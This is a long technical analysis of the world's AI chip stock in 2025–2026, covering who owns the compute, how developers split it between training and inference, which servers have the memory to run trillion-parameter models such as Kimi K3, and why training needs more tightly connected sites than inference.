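Google's purchases show that the growth comes from faster chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with a combined 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A year earlier, the quarterly total was also close to 800,000 chips but only 0.8 million H100e, so Google got 2.5 times the computing power from about the same number of chips. The new chips of 2026 are therefore mostly fast ones. Nvidia's are mostly Blackwells, because the company had not recorded any sales of Rubin, the next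 generation, by the end of July. Capacity for serving AI agents has grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit computing power.

The tenfold rise since Finnveden's post is not a like-for-like comparison, because the 2023 figure included ordinary graphics hardware and mostly used 32-bit speeds. At 32 bits, the AI chips of 2025 would run at only about a quarter of their 8-bit speed, or 10²² FLOP/s, and probably slower in practice because their designers focused on shorter formats.

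A fairer comparison uses one method for both dates. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 400,000 H100e by the end of March 2023, or 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 8 bits. This total is too low because it leaves out all of Nvidia's sales before 2022 and several other makers, but it suggests that the capacity of AI chips grew up to fiftyfold in less than three years. Finnveden's figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s, which was a guess about demand, is close to this estimate of the capacity of dedicated AI chips at the time.

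### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The developers of the best-known models own much less, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest frontier developers had available in December 2025.

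| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

These add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the running stock if the stock was 16 million H100e, and about half if it was 12 million.

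The estimate for OpenAI is more reliable than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that into chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of Nvidia models resembled Nvidia's sales, and that each chip, with its share of the server and other equipment, needed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 watts. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.6 million H100e, which is close to the power-based estimate. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Its interval is wider because a competitor is a less reliable source.

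The estimate for Google DeepMind involves a good deal of guesswork. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running, and its finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of the cloud half serves DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses, and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half. Together that makes 46% of Google's running chips, or 1.6 million H100e, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

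Recommender systems are one large use of AI compute outside the frontier labs. The models that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram are now large transformers, the same kind of network as a language model, and Meta has trained some of them on thousands of GPUs. Commentators in mid-2025 estimated that these models used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and probably needs a similar amount of compute.

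Another large part goes to cloud customers, including smaller developers of language models, companies that run open models such as DeepSeek's, and users of AI for images, video, biology and robotics. The table doesn't count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which equal perhaps a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the remainder, so its data don't show how much of the world's compute is running language models of any kind.

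The frontier developers' share is probably rising. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion, more than in the whole of 2025. Part of that money goes to SpaceX, which agreed in May to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's stock triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

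### Research, training and inference

Only a few companies have disclosed enough to show how they divide their compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which covers research and model training. R&D had a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, about $8 billion of it on R&D.

Anthropic spent a larger share of its compute budget on R&D, an estimated 60% in 2025. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models that year. Epoch AI infers that inference cost another $2.7 billion, because Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue.

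These R&D figures overstate how much compute goes into training the models that people use. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and only a minority to final training runs. Experiments also include a lot of inference, since researchers have to run a model to test it, so some of the compute that the accounts list as R&D is inference.

Epoch AI's estimates of the split stop at 2025, but Anthropic's revenue and compute spending give some indication of the split in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the company's annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, while its compute spending in the second quarter was about $6 billion, or $24 billion a year. At the old margin of 40%, inference would have cost $27 billion a year, more than the whole compute bill, so the margin must have risen. For inference to have stayed at 40% of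 compute spending, the margin would have had to reach almost 80%. More likely, inference now takes a larger share of Anthropic's compute than it did in 2025.

### The argument for equal spending

Epoch AI has also argued on theoretical grounds that a developer should spend similar amounts on training and inference. The argument depends on the developer being able to trade one for the other. A developer can train a smaller model on more data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2, and get the same quality with less computation per token. Or it can train less and let the model use more computation for each answer, for example by reasoning for longer.

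Suppose that, at a fixed quality, each 1% added to the training budget cuts the inference bill by 1%. Then the product of the two stays constant:

training spending × inference spending = K

If the product of training and inference spending is fixed at K, the total is lowest when a developer spends √K on each. A developer that spends $90 million on training and $10 million on inference could therefore serve the same users equally well by spending $30 million on each, since 90 × 10 = 30 × 30. Its total spending would fall from $100 million to $60 million.

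The equal split follows only if the trade is one for one. If each 1% of extra training saves e% of inference, the cheapest plan has

training spending = e × inference spending

With e = 0.5, training should get one-third of the compute. In practice, e changes as the model shrinks. A model trained by the Chinchilla rule uses the least training compute for its quality, so making it slightly smaller and training it on slightly more data adds almost no training compute and reduces the compute needed for every token at inference. Further reductions in size require increasingly more training compute for the same savings, and at some point a small model can't match the larger one however long it trains.

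OpenAI's even split in 2025 is weak evidence for the argument. The argument compares inference with training the model that customers use, which was a minority of OpenAI's R&D if 2025 resembled 2024. Experiments improve future models but don't reduce this year's inference bill. Also, a company whose sales are growing severalfold each year trains each model for a much larger market than it serves today, so its current inference spending can look low compared with what the argument recommends.

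### What developers could use for inference

Companies choose what share of their compute serves users, and that share can change much faster than the stock of chips. OpenAI used about half of its 1.7 million H100e for inference in 2025, but the chips in its research clusters could also run its models, as Finnveden's calculation assumes. Multiplying the world's FLOP/s by OpenAI's 50% would therefore give a figure based on the company's plans for that year, not an estimate of how much compute could run models.

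At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers together could have given at most about 6 million H100e to inference, and only by stopping all research. Going further would mean taking chips from other users. Cloud companies have contracts to honour, and Meta's recommender systems support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so these owners would want a good price for their chips. Some chips are already being reassigned. SpaceX, for example, used Colossus 1 for its own AI work until May 2026. If every owner agreed, the limit would be the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, minus the chips that can't hold the model.

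## What share of the world's chips has the memory to run a large model?

Nearly all of the world's AI chips can sit in a server or rack with enough memory for a 1-trillion-parameter model, although for about a fifth of the total the memory is barely enough. For a model almost three times as large, the share falls to a little over half. Gaming cards and other ordinary graphics chips, which made up most of the capacity in Finnveden's starting figure, can't hold either model.

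### Weights and cache

A model in use fills memory in two ways:

**memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + (cache bytes per token × tokens per user × users)**

Only the cache grows with the number of users and the length of their texts. According to Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs 500 GB for its weights at 4 bits, plus 0.28 GB of cache for each user with 8,000 tokens or 4.5 GB for each user with 128,000. With about 110 users at 128,000 tokens each, the cache takes up as much memory as the weights.

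The size of the cache depends more on a model's design than on its number of parameters. In the oldest design, every layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each of its attention heads. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads of 128 numbers each, which comes to 0.8 MB per token at 16 bits. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that 128,000 tokens, more than Llama 2 can read, would take 104.9 GB, four times as much as the model's weights. Later models share keys and values between heads, so the much larger Llama-3.1-405B needs 66.1 GB. DeepSeek-V2 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values into a single vector of 576 numbers per layer, and needs only 8.8 GB. Kimi K2.6 uses the same method.

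A small model can therefore have a large cache. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 30.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, each with four key-value heads of 128 numbers, according to *Memory Inception* (2026). At 8 bits per number, its cache for 128,000 tokens works out at 6.3 GB. This is 40% more than Kimi K2.6 needs, though Kimi K2.6 has over thirty times as many parameters.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but a smaller cache than K2.6. Only 24 of its 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, and the other 69 keep a state of fixed size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the size of the growing cache as 22.9 GiB per million tokens at 16 bits. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates about 24 GiB, using partly assumed dimensions, and about 2.5 TiB for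 the same model with full attention in every layer. On these figures, a K3 user with 128,000 tokens needs about 3.4 GB of memory, including 0.2 GB for the fixed state.

K3's weights are the harder part to fit. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark of coding agents, that the model does not fit on a B200 server, whose eight chips have 1.44 TB of memory. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the cloud company Thunder Compute, lists the weights at 1.4 TB, which is what they would take up at exactly half a byte each. One reason the model does not fit is probably its number format, MXFP4, which stores an extra 8-bit scale factor for every 32 weights. If all of K3's weights use it, they take up about 1.49 TB.

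### What fits in one server or rack

The table shows how many users with 128,000 tokens each could share one copy of the model in a single scale-up domain. It assumes that weights and cache can use all the memory, with the cache at 8 bits for K2.6 and 16 bits for K3.

| Hardware | Memory per chip | Chips | Total memory | Users of Kimi K2.6 | Users of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 or H100 server | 80 GB | 8 | 640 GB | 31 | Doesn't fit |
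| Nvidia H20 server | 96 GB | 8 | 768 GB | 60 | Doesn't fit |
| Nvidia H200 server | 141 GB | 8 | 1,128 GB | 140 | Doesn't fit |
| Nvidia B200 server | 180 GB | 8 | 1,440 GB | 210 | Doesn't fit |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 186 GB | 72 | 13.4 TB | 2,900 | 3,500 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 288 GB | 72 | 20.7 TB | 4,500 | 5,700 |
| AMD MI300X server | 192 GB | 8 | 1,536 GB | 230 | 14 |
| Google TPU v5e pod | 16 GB | 256 | 4.1 TB | 800 | 780 |
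| Google TPU v6e pod | 32 GB | 256 | 8.2 TB | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 server | 96 GB | 16 | 1,536 GB | 230 | 14 |
| Amazon Trainium2 UltraServer | 96 GB | 64 | 6.1 TB | 1,260 | 1,380 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B server | 64 GB | 8 | 512 GB | 2 | Doesn't fit |
| Huawei Ascend 910C CloudMatrix | 128 GB | 384 | 49 TB | 10,900 | 14,200 |
| Gaming card | 24 or 32 GB | 1 | 24 or 32 GB | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

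The memory sizes for the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and those for the Nvidia racks come from Epoch AI. The others are standard specifications, though Epoch AI treats the memory sizes of Huawei's and Amazon's chips as estimates. An operator would usually split a large pod among several copies of a model.

At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K2.6's weights leave 140 GB free on eight H100s, enough for 31 users with 128,000 tokens each or 500 users with 8,000. These counts are optimistic. A 4-bit file is usually somewhat larger than this, because it includes scale factors and often keeps some layers at higher precision, and the serving software also needs working memory. If the weights are 10% larger and the software takes 10% of the memory, only five users with 128,000 tokens each fit.

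The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it also counts as 1 H100e. But an H200 server has room for 140 users with long contexts, compared with 31 for an H100 server. The weights take up 500 GB in either server, so all the extra memory goes to the cache. The newest racks hold about 40 of these users per GB200 chip and 63 per GB300 chip, compared with 4 per H100, although a Blackwell chip does only about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100.

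Quilici and colleagues measured this effect with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They replayed recorded coding-agent sessions, with a median input of 88,000 tokens, on servers with eight B200s or eight B300s. The B300 has about 50% more memory than the B200, but the B300 server could cache nearly twice as many tokens, about 43 million compared with 22 million.

Google's TPUs qualify only because of their large pods. A v6e does almost as much arithmetic as an H100 but has only 32 GB of memory, so eight of them could hold only about half of Kimi K2.6's weights. Huawei's 910B has twice as much memory as a v6e, but its usual server has only eight chips, which leaves 12 GB across the whole server after loading the weights.

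### How much of the stock qualifies

We calculated the shares below from these memory sizes and the 17.3 million H100e of AI chips sold by about autumn 2025.

The strict test requires one scale-up domain to hold the model's 4-bit weights and the context of at least ten users, at 128,000 tokens each, with 10% of the memory set aside for software. The loose test allows the operator to split the model across up to four servers over an ordinary data-centre network, and neither test measures speed.

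The calculation needs a few assumptions, because sales figures don't fully show which chips have how much memory or how owners group them:

- **H100 or H200.** Epoch AI's sales database combines the two. Its separate study of memory shipments suggests that H200s made up about 5% of Hopper sales in the second quarter of 2024, 55% by the fourth and 85% by early 2025. Applied to the quarterly sales, those shares imply about 1.2 million H200s. Press reports point to about 1.3 million shipped, which is the number used here.
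- **Rack or server.** Epoch AI describes the 72-chip rack as overwhelmingly the most popular form for Blackwell. We assume that 80% of Blackwells are in racks.
- **Amazon and Huawei.** We assume that half of the Trainium2 chips are in 64-chip UltraServers and half of the Ascend 910Cs are in 384-chip systems. Either guess could easily be wrong.

| Chips | Million H100e | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
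|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell racks and B300 servers | 5.6 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 servers | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| H200 | 1.3 | Yes | No |
| H100, H800, A100 and A800 | 3.4 | Barely | No |
| H20 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Google TPUs | 3.1 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X and newer | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Trainium2 | 0.9 | Yes | Half |
| Ascend 910C | 0.5 | Yes | Half |
| Ascend 910B, AMD MI300A and older Amazon chips | 0.4 | No | No |

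Adding up the rows gives these usable shares, as far as memory is concerned:

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | About 100% | About 100% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 78–98% | About 100% |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.5 TB | 56% | At least 98% |

Every chip in the table can hold the small model's weights. Only the 16 GB chips, mainly Google's TPU v5e, would have to be used in pairs to leave enough memory for serving users.

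The wide range for the 1-trillion model comes almost entirely from H100 and A100 servers. For a chatbot with short conversations they clearly count, since even after generous allowances for overhead each server has room for about 90 users with 8,000 tokens. For agents with long histories, a server that holds somewhere between five and thirty of them is a poor use of eight expensive chips, and 78% is the better figure. (Some A100s have only 40 GB and fail outright, but all the A100s and A800s together are just 2% of the stock.)

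For the 2.8-trillion model, the assumptions about racks and pods matter more, and plausible changes to them put the strict share anywhere from about 50% to 65%. The cutoff date also matters, because the stock used here includes only the first few weeks of the last quarter of 2025. Over that whole quarter, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e and Google 976,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Most of the missing chips are Blackwells and recent TPUs, and including them would raise the strict share to just over 60%.

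Finnveden suspected that 25% of the world's compute was too high a figure because many GPUs lacked the memory. This looks too pessimistic for Kimi K3, the largest open model of 2026, running on dedicated AI chips. It may also be too pessimistic for some closed models, since Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.

Memory would become a constraint again for much larger models. Finnveden's 11-trillion-parameter model would need 5.5 TB at 4 bits, and by the strict test a little under half of the stock could hold it. The 73-trillion-parameter Kimi K2-style version would need 37 TB, more than any Nvidia rack in the table has. Only Google's largest pods (thousands of v4, v5p or v7 chips) and Huawei's 384-chip systems could hold it, and together they made up about 5% of the stock in 2025. That share has probably grown since, because most of the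 TPUs Google bought in 2026 were v7s or newer.

Almost every chip passes the loose test, but the test currently overstates what operators can use. Four servers with 32 H100s between them have 2.56 TB of memory, enough for Kimi K3 and about 300 users with long contexts. But Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips, which include the H100, run K3 poorly, partly because the model is so large and partly because the engineers who maintain the serving software have not optimised it for K3 on Hopper. NVIDIA lists only Blackwell as supported hardware for K3. Thunder Compute says Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators in one tightly connected system. If that were a requirement, the strict share would fall only from 56% to 52%, because most of the chips that pass the strict test are already in groups that large.

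### Fitting a model into less memory

The easiest way to raise the share is to use fewer bits per weight. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* is a version of K3 that averages 2.5 bits per weight, going by its name. Its weights would take up about 875 GB, which fits in a single H200 server with room for about 75 users with long contexts. The strict share for K3 would rise from 56% to about 76%. Using fewer bits reduces accuracy, because each weight can take fewer values. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so a 2.5-bit version goes below the precision the model was built for. Chips also don't multiply 2.5-bit numbers directly, so they have to do extra work to unpack them into a longer format first.

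Compressing the KV cache makes room for more users, though it doesn't help the weights fit. Eight H100s could hold Llama-3.1-405B at 4 bits with about 440 GB to spare, three times as much as with Kimi K2.6. Yet they would have room for only 13 users with long contexts at an 8-bit cache, compared with 31 for Kimi. Compression also requires more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that latent attention roughly quadruples the computation for attention during decode, because the model works directly with the compressed vectors, which are longer than those an ordinary head uses.

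K3's fixed-size states save even more memory on long texts, but below about 8,000 tokens they take up more room than the growing cache. They also can't preserve every detail as a text grows, which is presumably why Moonshot kept full attention in 24 layers.

These changes require a developer to train a new model. An operator who must use an existing one can split its layers between servers. With two B200 servers, one would hold the first half of K3's layers and the other the second half. For each token, the first server sends the second a vector of 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB at 16 bits each, which an ordinary network can easily carry. But each token has to go through the servers in turn, so one server sits idle while the other works unless it has other users' tokens to process.

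Software has been a bigger problem than the network. Operators usually speed up decode with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. In vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, it did not work with split layers until shortly before August 2026. Quilici and colleagues call the resulting speed of K3 on B200s "horrible". AMD's MI355X was much faster at the time, partly because one server had enough memory to hold the model.

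Another option is to spread a model's experts over many chips instead of splitting its layers. Every token then has to travel to the experts selected for it and back in nearly every layer, so this works best inside a rack with fast links.

Operators can also move part of the cache to the ordinary memory attached to the server's main processor. This suits agents well, because an agent often waits for a program to run or a file to load, and the chip doesn't need that agent's cache while it waits. In the tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a B200 server with 196 agents had 73% of the earlier text it needed in fast memory and almost 20% more in ordinary memory. Without ordinary memory, it would have had to process that additional text again. A B300 server with 384 agents had 91% in fast memory and little need for ordinary memory.

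The speed of the connection between the two kinds of memory limits this approach. An H100's PCIe link carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so one long Kimi K2.6 cache takes about 70 milliseconds to cross it. That adds little to the delay for an agent that has already been waiting several seconds, but fetching the cache again for every token would be too slow on any chip. Quilici and colleagues found that as the number of users grew, H200 servers had to rely heavily on ordinary memory and the delays became unreasonable. They also found that ordinary memory works best when it has 1.5 to 3 times the capacity of the cache in fast memory, because the software normally keeps a second copy of that whole cache there.

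### Gaming cards and home computers

Epoch AI's counts leave out gaming GPUs, so any estimate of their total computing power is a guess. If 100 million are in use and the average card has 5–10% of an H100's 8-bit speed, together they have 5 to 10 million H100e, a quarter to a half as much as the world's AI chips had at the end of 2025. AI Impacts' count for early 2023, which was mostly ordinary graphics hardware, gives a similar total of 4 to 8 million H100e if that hardware runs two to four times as fast at 8 bits as at 32.

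Much of this hardware can run a useful model. A card with 24 GB can hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, with about 9 GB left over. That is enough for one user with 128,000 tokens of context or about twenty users with 8,000 each. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Many cheaper gaming cards, though, have only 8 or 12 GB and can run only smaller models.

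A 1-trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2.6 is too large to fit on a single card. Its weights alone would fill sixteen 32 GB cards or twenty-one 24 GB cards. A home computer with over 500 GB of ordinary memory could store the weights there and send them to the card as needed, but few people own one. It would also be slow, because each token uses 16 GB of active weights, which take a quarter of a second to cross a 64 GB/s link. That limits a single user to about four tokens per second, well below Epoch AI's floor of 35.

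Owners could also pool their cards over the internet, with each card holding a few layers. Each card would pass on only 14 KB per token, which takes about two milliseconds to upload on a 50 megabit per second connection. The main obstacle is the delay between homes. If a token has to pass through twenty cards and each step takes 40 milliseconds, the model writes little more than one token per second, however fast the cards are. Long inputs would also be slow, because each home would have to pass on 1.4 GB for a 100,000-token input, which takes almost four minutes on the same connection.

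Borzunov and colleagues built such a system, described in *Petals* (2022). It ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer GPUs at about one token per second. This was faster than running the model on one machine and fetching its weights from slower memory. Borzunov and colleagues considered it fast enough for many interactive uses, but it is about 35 times too slow by the standard of commercial services in 2026, even though BLOOM has less than a fifth of Kimi K2.6's parameters.

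A network of gaming cards is better suited to work that nobody is waiting for, such as labelling a large collection of documents. Many requests can move through the chain at once, so the total output can be much higher than one token per second even though each request is slow. But the owners would have to leave their computers on and pay for the electricity, and the chain would break whenever one of them started a game. For most such jobs, running a separate small model on each card would be easier.

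## Why can fewer chips train a large model than run one?

Almost any AI chip could help train a large model, but most are not at a suitable site. The chips in a training run have to combine their results at every step, so a run normally uses one site, or a few sites with very fast connections between them. The largest site has 3–4% of the world's AI compute. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other, so operators can run them on scattered servers and racks. Finnveden's footnote was right that training depends more on specialised hardware, which is mostly the network rather than the chips.

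The limit is much looser for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because most of the work in that stage is generating text.

### Training memory

The standard figure for training memory is 16 bytes per parameter, from *ZeRO* (2020), a paper by Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft. It applies to mixed-precision training with Adam, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). In mixed-precision training, chips do most of the arithmetic at 16 bits but keep a more precise copy of the weights.

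| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight at 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient at 16 bits | 2 |
| Exact copy of the weight at 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

Training needs a 32-bit copy of the parameters because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 1 trillion parameters takes 16 TB of memory, which would fill 200 H100s, while serving it at 4 bits takes 0.5 TB. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, though developers can discard some of them and recalculate them during the backward pass.

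Low-precision training has reduced the total memory per parameter only a little. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 mostly with 8-bit multiplication and stored Adam's two averages at 16 bits, but it kept the exact weights and the gradients at 32 bits, so it still needed about 13 bytes per parameter. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, an optimiser that stores one average instead of two for most weights.

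The 32-fold gap between 16 TB and 0.5 TB matters less than it seems, because a large training run needs thousands of chips for speed anyway. *ZeRO* introduced a way to divide the 16 bytes per parameter among the chips so that no chip has to store them all. Split over 1,024 GPUs, the 16 TB comes to 16 GB each, and over 10,000 it comes to 1.6 GB. Moonshot spread each copy of Kimi K2 over 256 H800s, and the weights, gradients and optimiser data took up about 30 GB of each chip's 80 GB. This requires more communication, since each chip has to fetch whatever it doesn't store.

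### Gradient exchange

In a synchronous run, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch. The chips then add up the gradients from all the copies and apply the same update to each one, so every copy starts the next step with identical weights. No copy can start that step until the slowest one has finished its part of the batch.

Suppose a developer trains a model like Kimi K2 at two sites, with half of the model's copies at each. At every step, each site adds up its gradients and sends the total to the other. That total is one trillion gradients at 2 bytes each, or 2 TB. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million, which took about 230,000 steps. If the run lasted 90 days, each step took 34 seconds.

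The time the 2 TB takes to arrive depends on the speed of the link, and the table below uses speeds from these sources. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes Meta's largest cluster, where each GPU has 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) of network capacity. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives the capacity between two of that cluster's regions as 16 to 48 million Gbps, shared by all jobs. In a simulation of long-distance fibre in *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), one wavelength of light could carry 52 billion 16-bit values per second over 1,000 km. Google has tested training over links of 2 to 5 Gbps between its data centres. The speed for the home connection is a typical upload speed from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

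| Link between the two halves | Speed | One exchange | 230,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's regional links | 16 million Gbps | 0.001 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Network ports of 256 GPUs in one cluster | 205,000 Gbps | 0.08 seconds | 5 hours |
| One wavelength over 1,000 km of fibre | 830 Gbps | 19 seconds | 51 days |
| Ordinary link between data centres | 5 Gbps | 53 minutes | 23 years |
| Home internet upload | 0.06 Gbps | 3 days | 2,000 years |

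Epoch AI similarly estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 over the internet in this way would take 5,000 years.

A company that owns enough fibre can still run ordinary synchronous training across distant sites. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, which is negligible compared with a 34-second step. One fibre can carry dozens of wavelengths, and with ten of them each exchange would take about 2 seconds. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way across several data centres.

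The chips that share a single copy of the model have to exchange much more data. In each of Kimi K2's 60 expert layers, a token's vector of 7,168 numbers (14 KB) goes to eight experts, and eight results of the same size come back. The backward pass repeats this traffic in reverse. The total is 27 MB per token, or about 1,800 TB for a batch of 67 million tokens, which is 900 times as much as the gradients. Engineers can reduce this traffic by placing experts on the same server or using shorter number formats, but each copy still has to be within one well-connected cluster.

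Not every supercomputer has a network suited to training large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that interconnect bottlenecks had made pretraining a model of about 1 trillion parameters on shared public machines seem infeasible. Simpson credits more flexible training software with making it possible.

Inference also requires traffic between experts, and it benefits considerably from large racks. But this traffic stays within one copy of the model, so a group of 8 to 72 chips counts towards the world's inference capacity wherever it is.

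### Failures

A synchronous run also has to stop when one of its parts breaks. Lee and colleagues point out that a problem on a single host can slow or halt an entire job. Meta's training of its Muse Wonder models was interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would stop about every five hours, and a job on 100,000 would stop every 28 minutes. A 72-chip rack serving users would stop once every 27 days, and the other racks would keep running.

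Despite failures, Meta kept its chips doing useful work more than 85% of the time in pretraining, and later changes raised the interval between failures to 54,000 GPU-hours. So failures currently waste some of a large cluster's time but don't make large runs impossible.

Larger runs would lose more time to chip failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) simulates runs in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 150,000 chips, a synchronous run did useful work 88% of the time if it could drop the failed part and continue with the rest, and 72% if it couldn't. With 1.2 million chips, the figures fell to 58% and 27%.

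Those assumptions are pessimistic, because 47,000 hours is more than five years. If an interruption at Meta is comparable to a failure in the simulation, a run on 1.2 million of Meta's GPUs would fail about as often as a run on 220,000 simulated chips. By the simulation's figures, the run on Meta's GPUs would then do useful work 80–88% of the time.

### The largest site

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and other public sources. These were the five with the most computing power in late 2026:

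| Site | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1.48 million |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 0.82 million |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 0.77 million |

If the world's stock grew as Epoch AI forecast, roughly 40 million H100e were running by then. Colossus 2 would have 3.7% of that, and all five sites together would have 12%. The largest site's share was similar a year earlier, when New Carlisle had 470,000 H100e, about 3% of the 16 million then running.

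According to Epoch AI, the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. That is 3.3× a year, only slightly faster than the growth of the world's stock. The largest site planned for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100e. If chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year, that would again be between 3% and 4% of the chips in operation.

Even these figures may overstate how many chips one run can use. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 km of each other as one site, whether or not a network connects them. Several companies can also share a site, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2.

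For all but the very largest models, the size of the site hardly matters. A run like Kimi K2's needs only about 1,000 H800s for 90 days, and many data centres have that capacity. At 20% of its 8-bit peak, Colossus 2 could do 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about 1,500 times what Moonshot needed for Kimi K2 and 90 times Nesov's estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth.

Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, argues that developers no longer need sites this large. Lockwood worked on training clusters at Microsoft before joining the storage company VAST. By Lockwood's account, OpenAI trained a huge model on Microsoft's biggest cluster, released it in February 2025 and shut it down five months later. OpenAI's first reasoning model was much more successful, and Lockwood infers that it was trained on a smaller, older cluster. In data on about two dozen recent production runs, developers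 seemed to prefer training moderately sized models for hours or days.

Lockwood attributes the giant sites mostly to sunk costs, since companies began planning them around the time of GPT-4. Sunk costs may explain the sites that opened in 2025 and 2026, but they are a weak explanation for plans to build sites more than twice as large as Colossus 2 by 2028. Lee and colleagues also say that Prometheus will eventually have about 1 million GPUs working in lockstep. Still, a company can use a giant site to serve customers or run many smaller experiments, so its size doesn't prove that a single training run will fill it.

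### Export-limited chips in China

American export controls have led to chips that are weak in one respect and strong in others. After the first rules in 2022, Nvidia designed the H800, whose links to other chips in the server are less than half as fast as the H100's. The slower links made the engineering harder, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s, and Moonshot later trained Kimi K2 on them.

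The 2023 rules limited computing speed instead, and Nvidia responded with the H20. It has more memory than an H100 and the same fast links, but only 15% of the 8-bit speed. It can train a large model, but its low speed makes it a poor choice. A developer would need about 6,700 H20s to replace 1,000 H800s in a training run. Those H20s would use nearly four times as much electricity, at up to 400 watts each compared with 700 for an H800.

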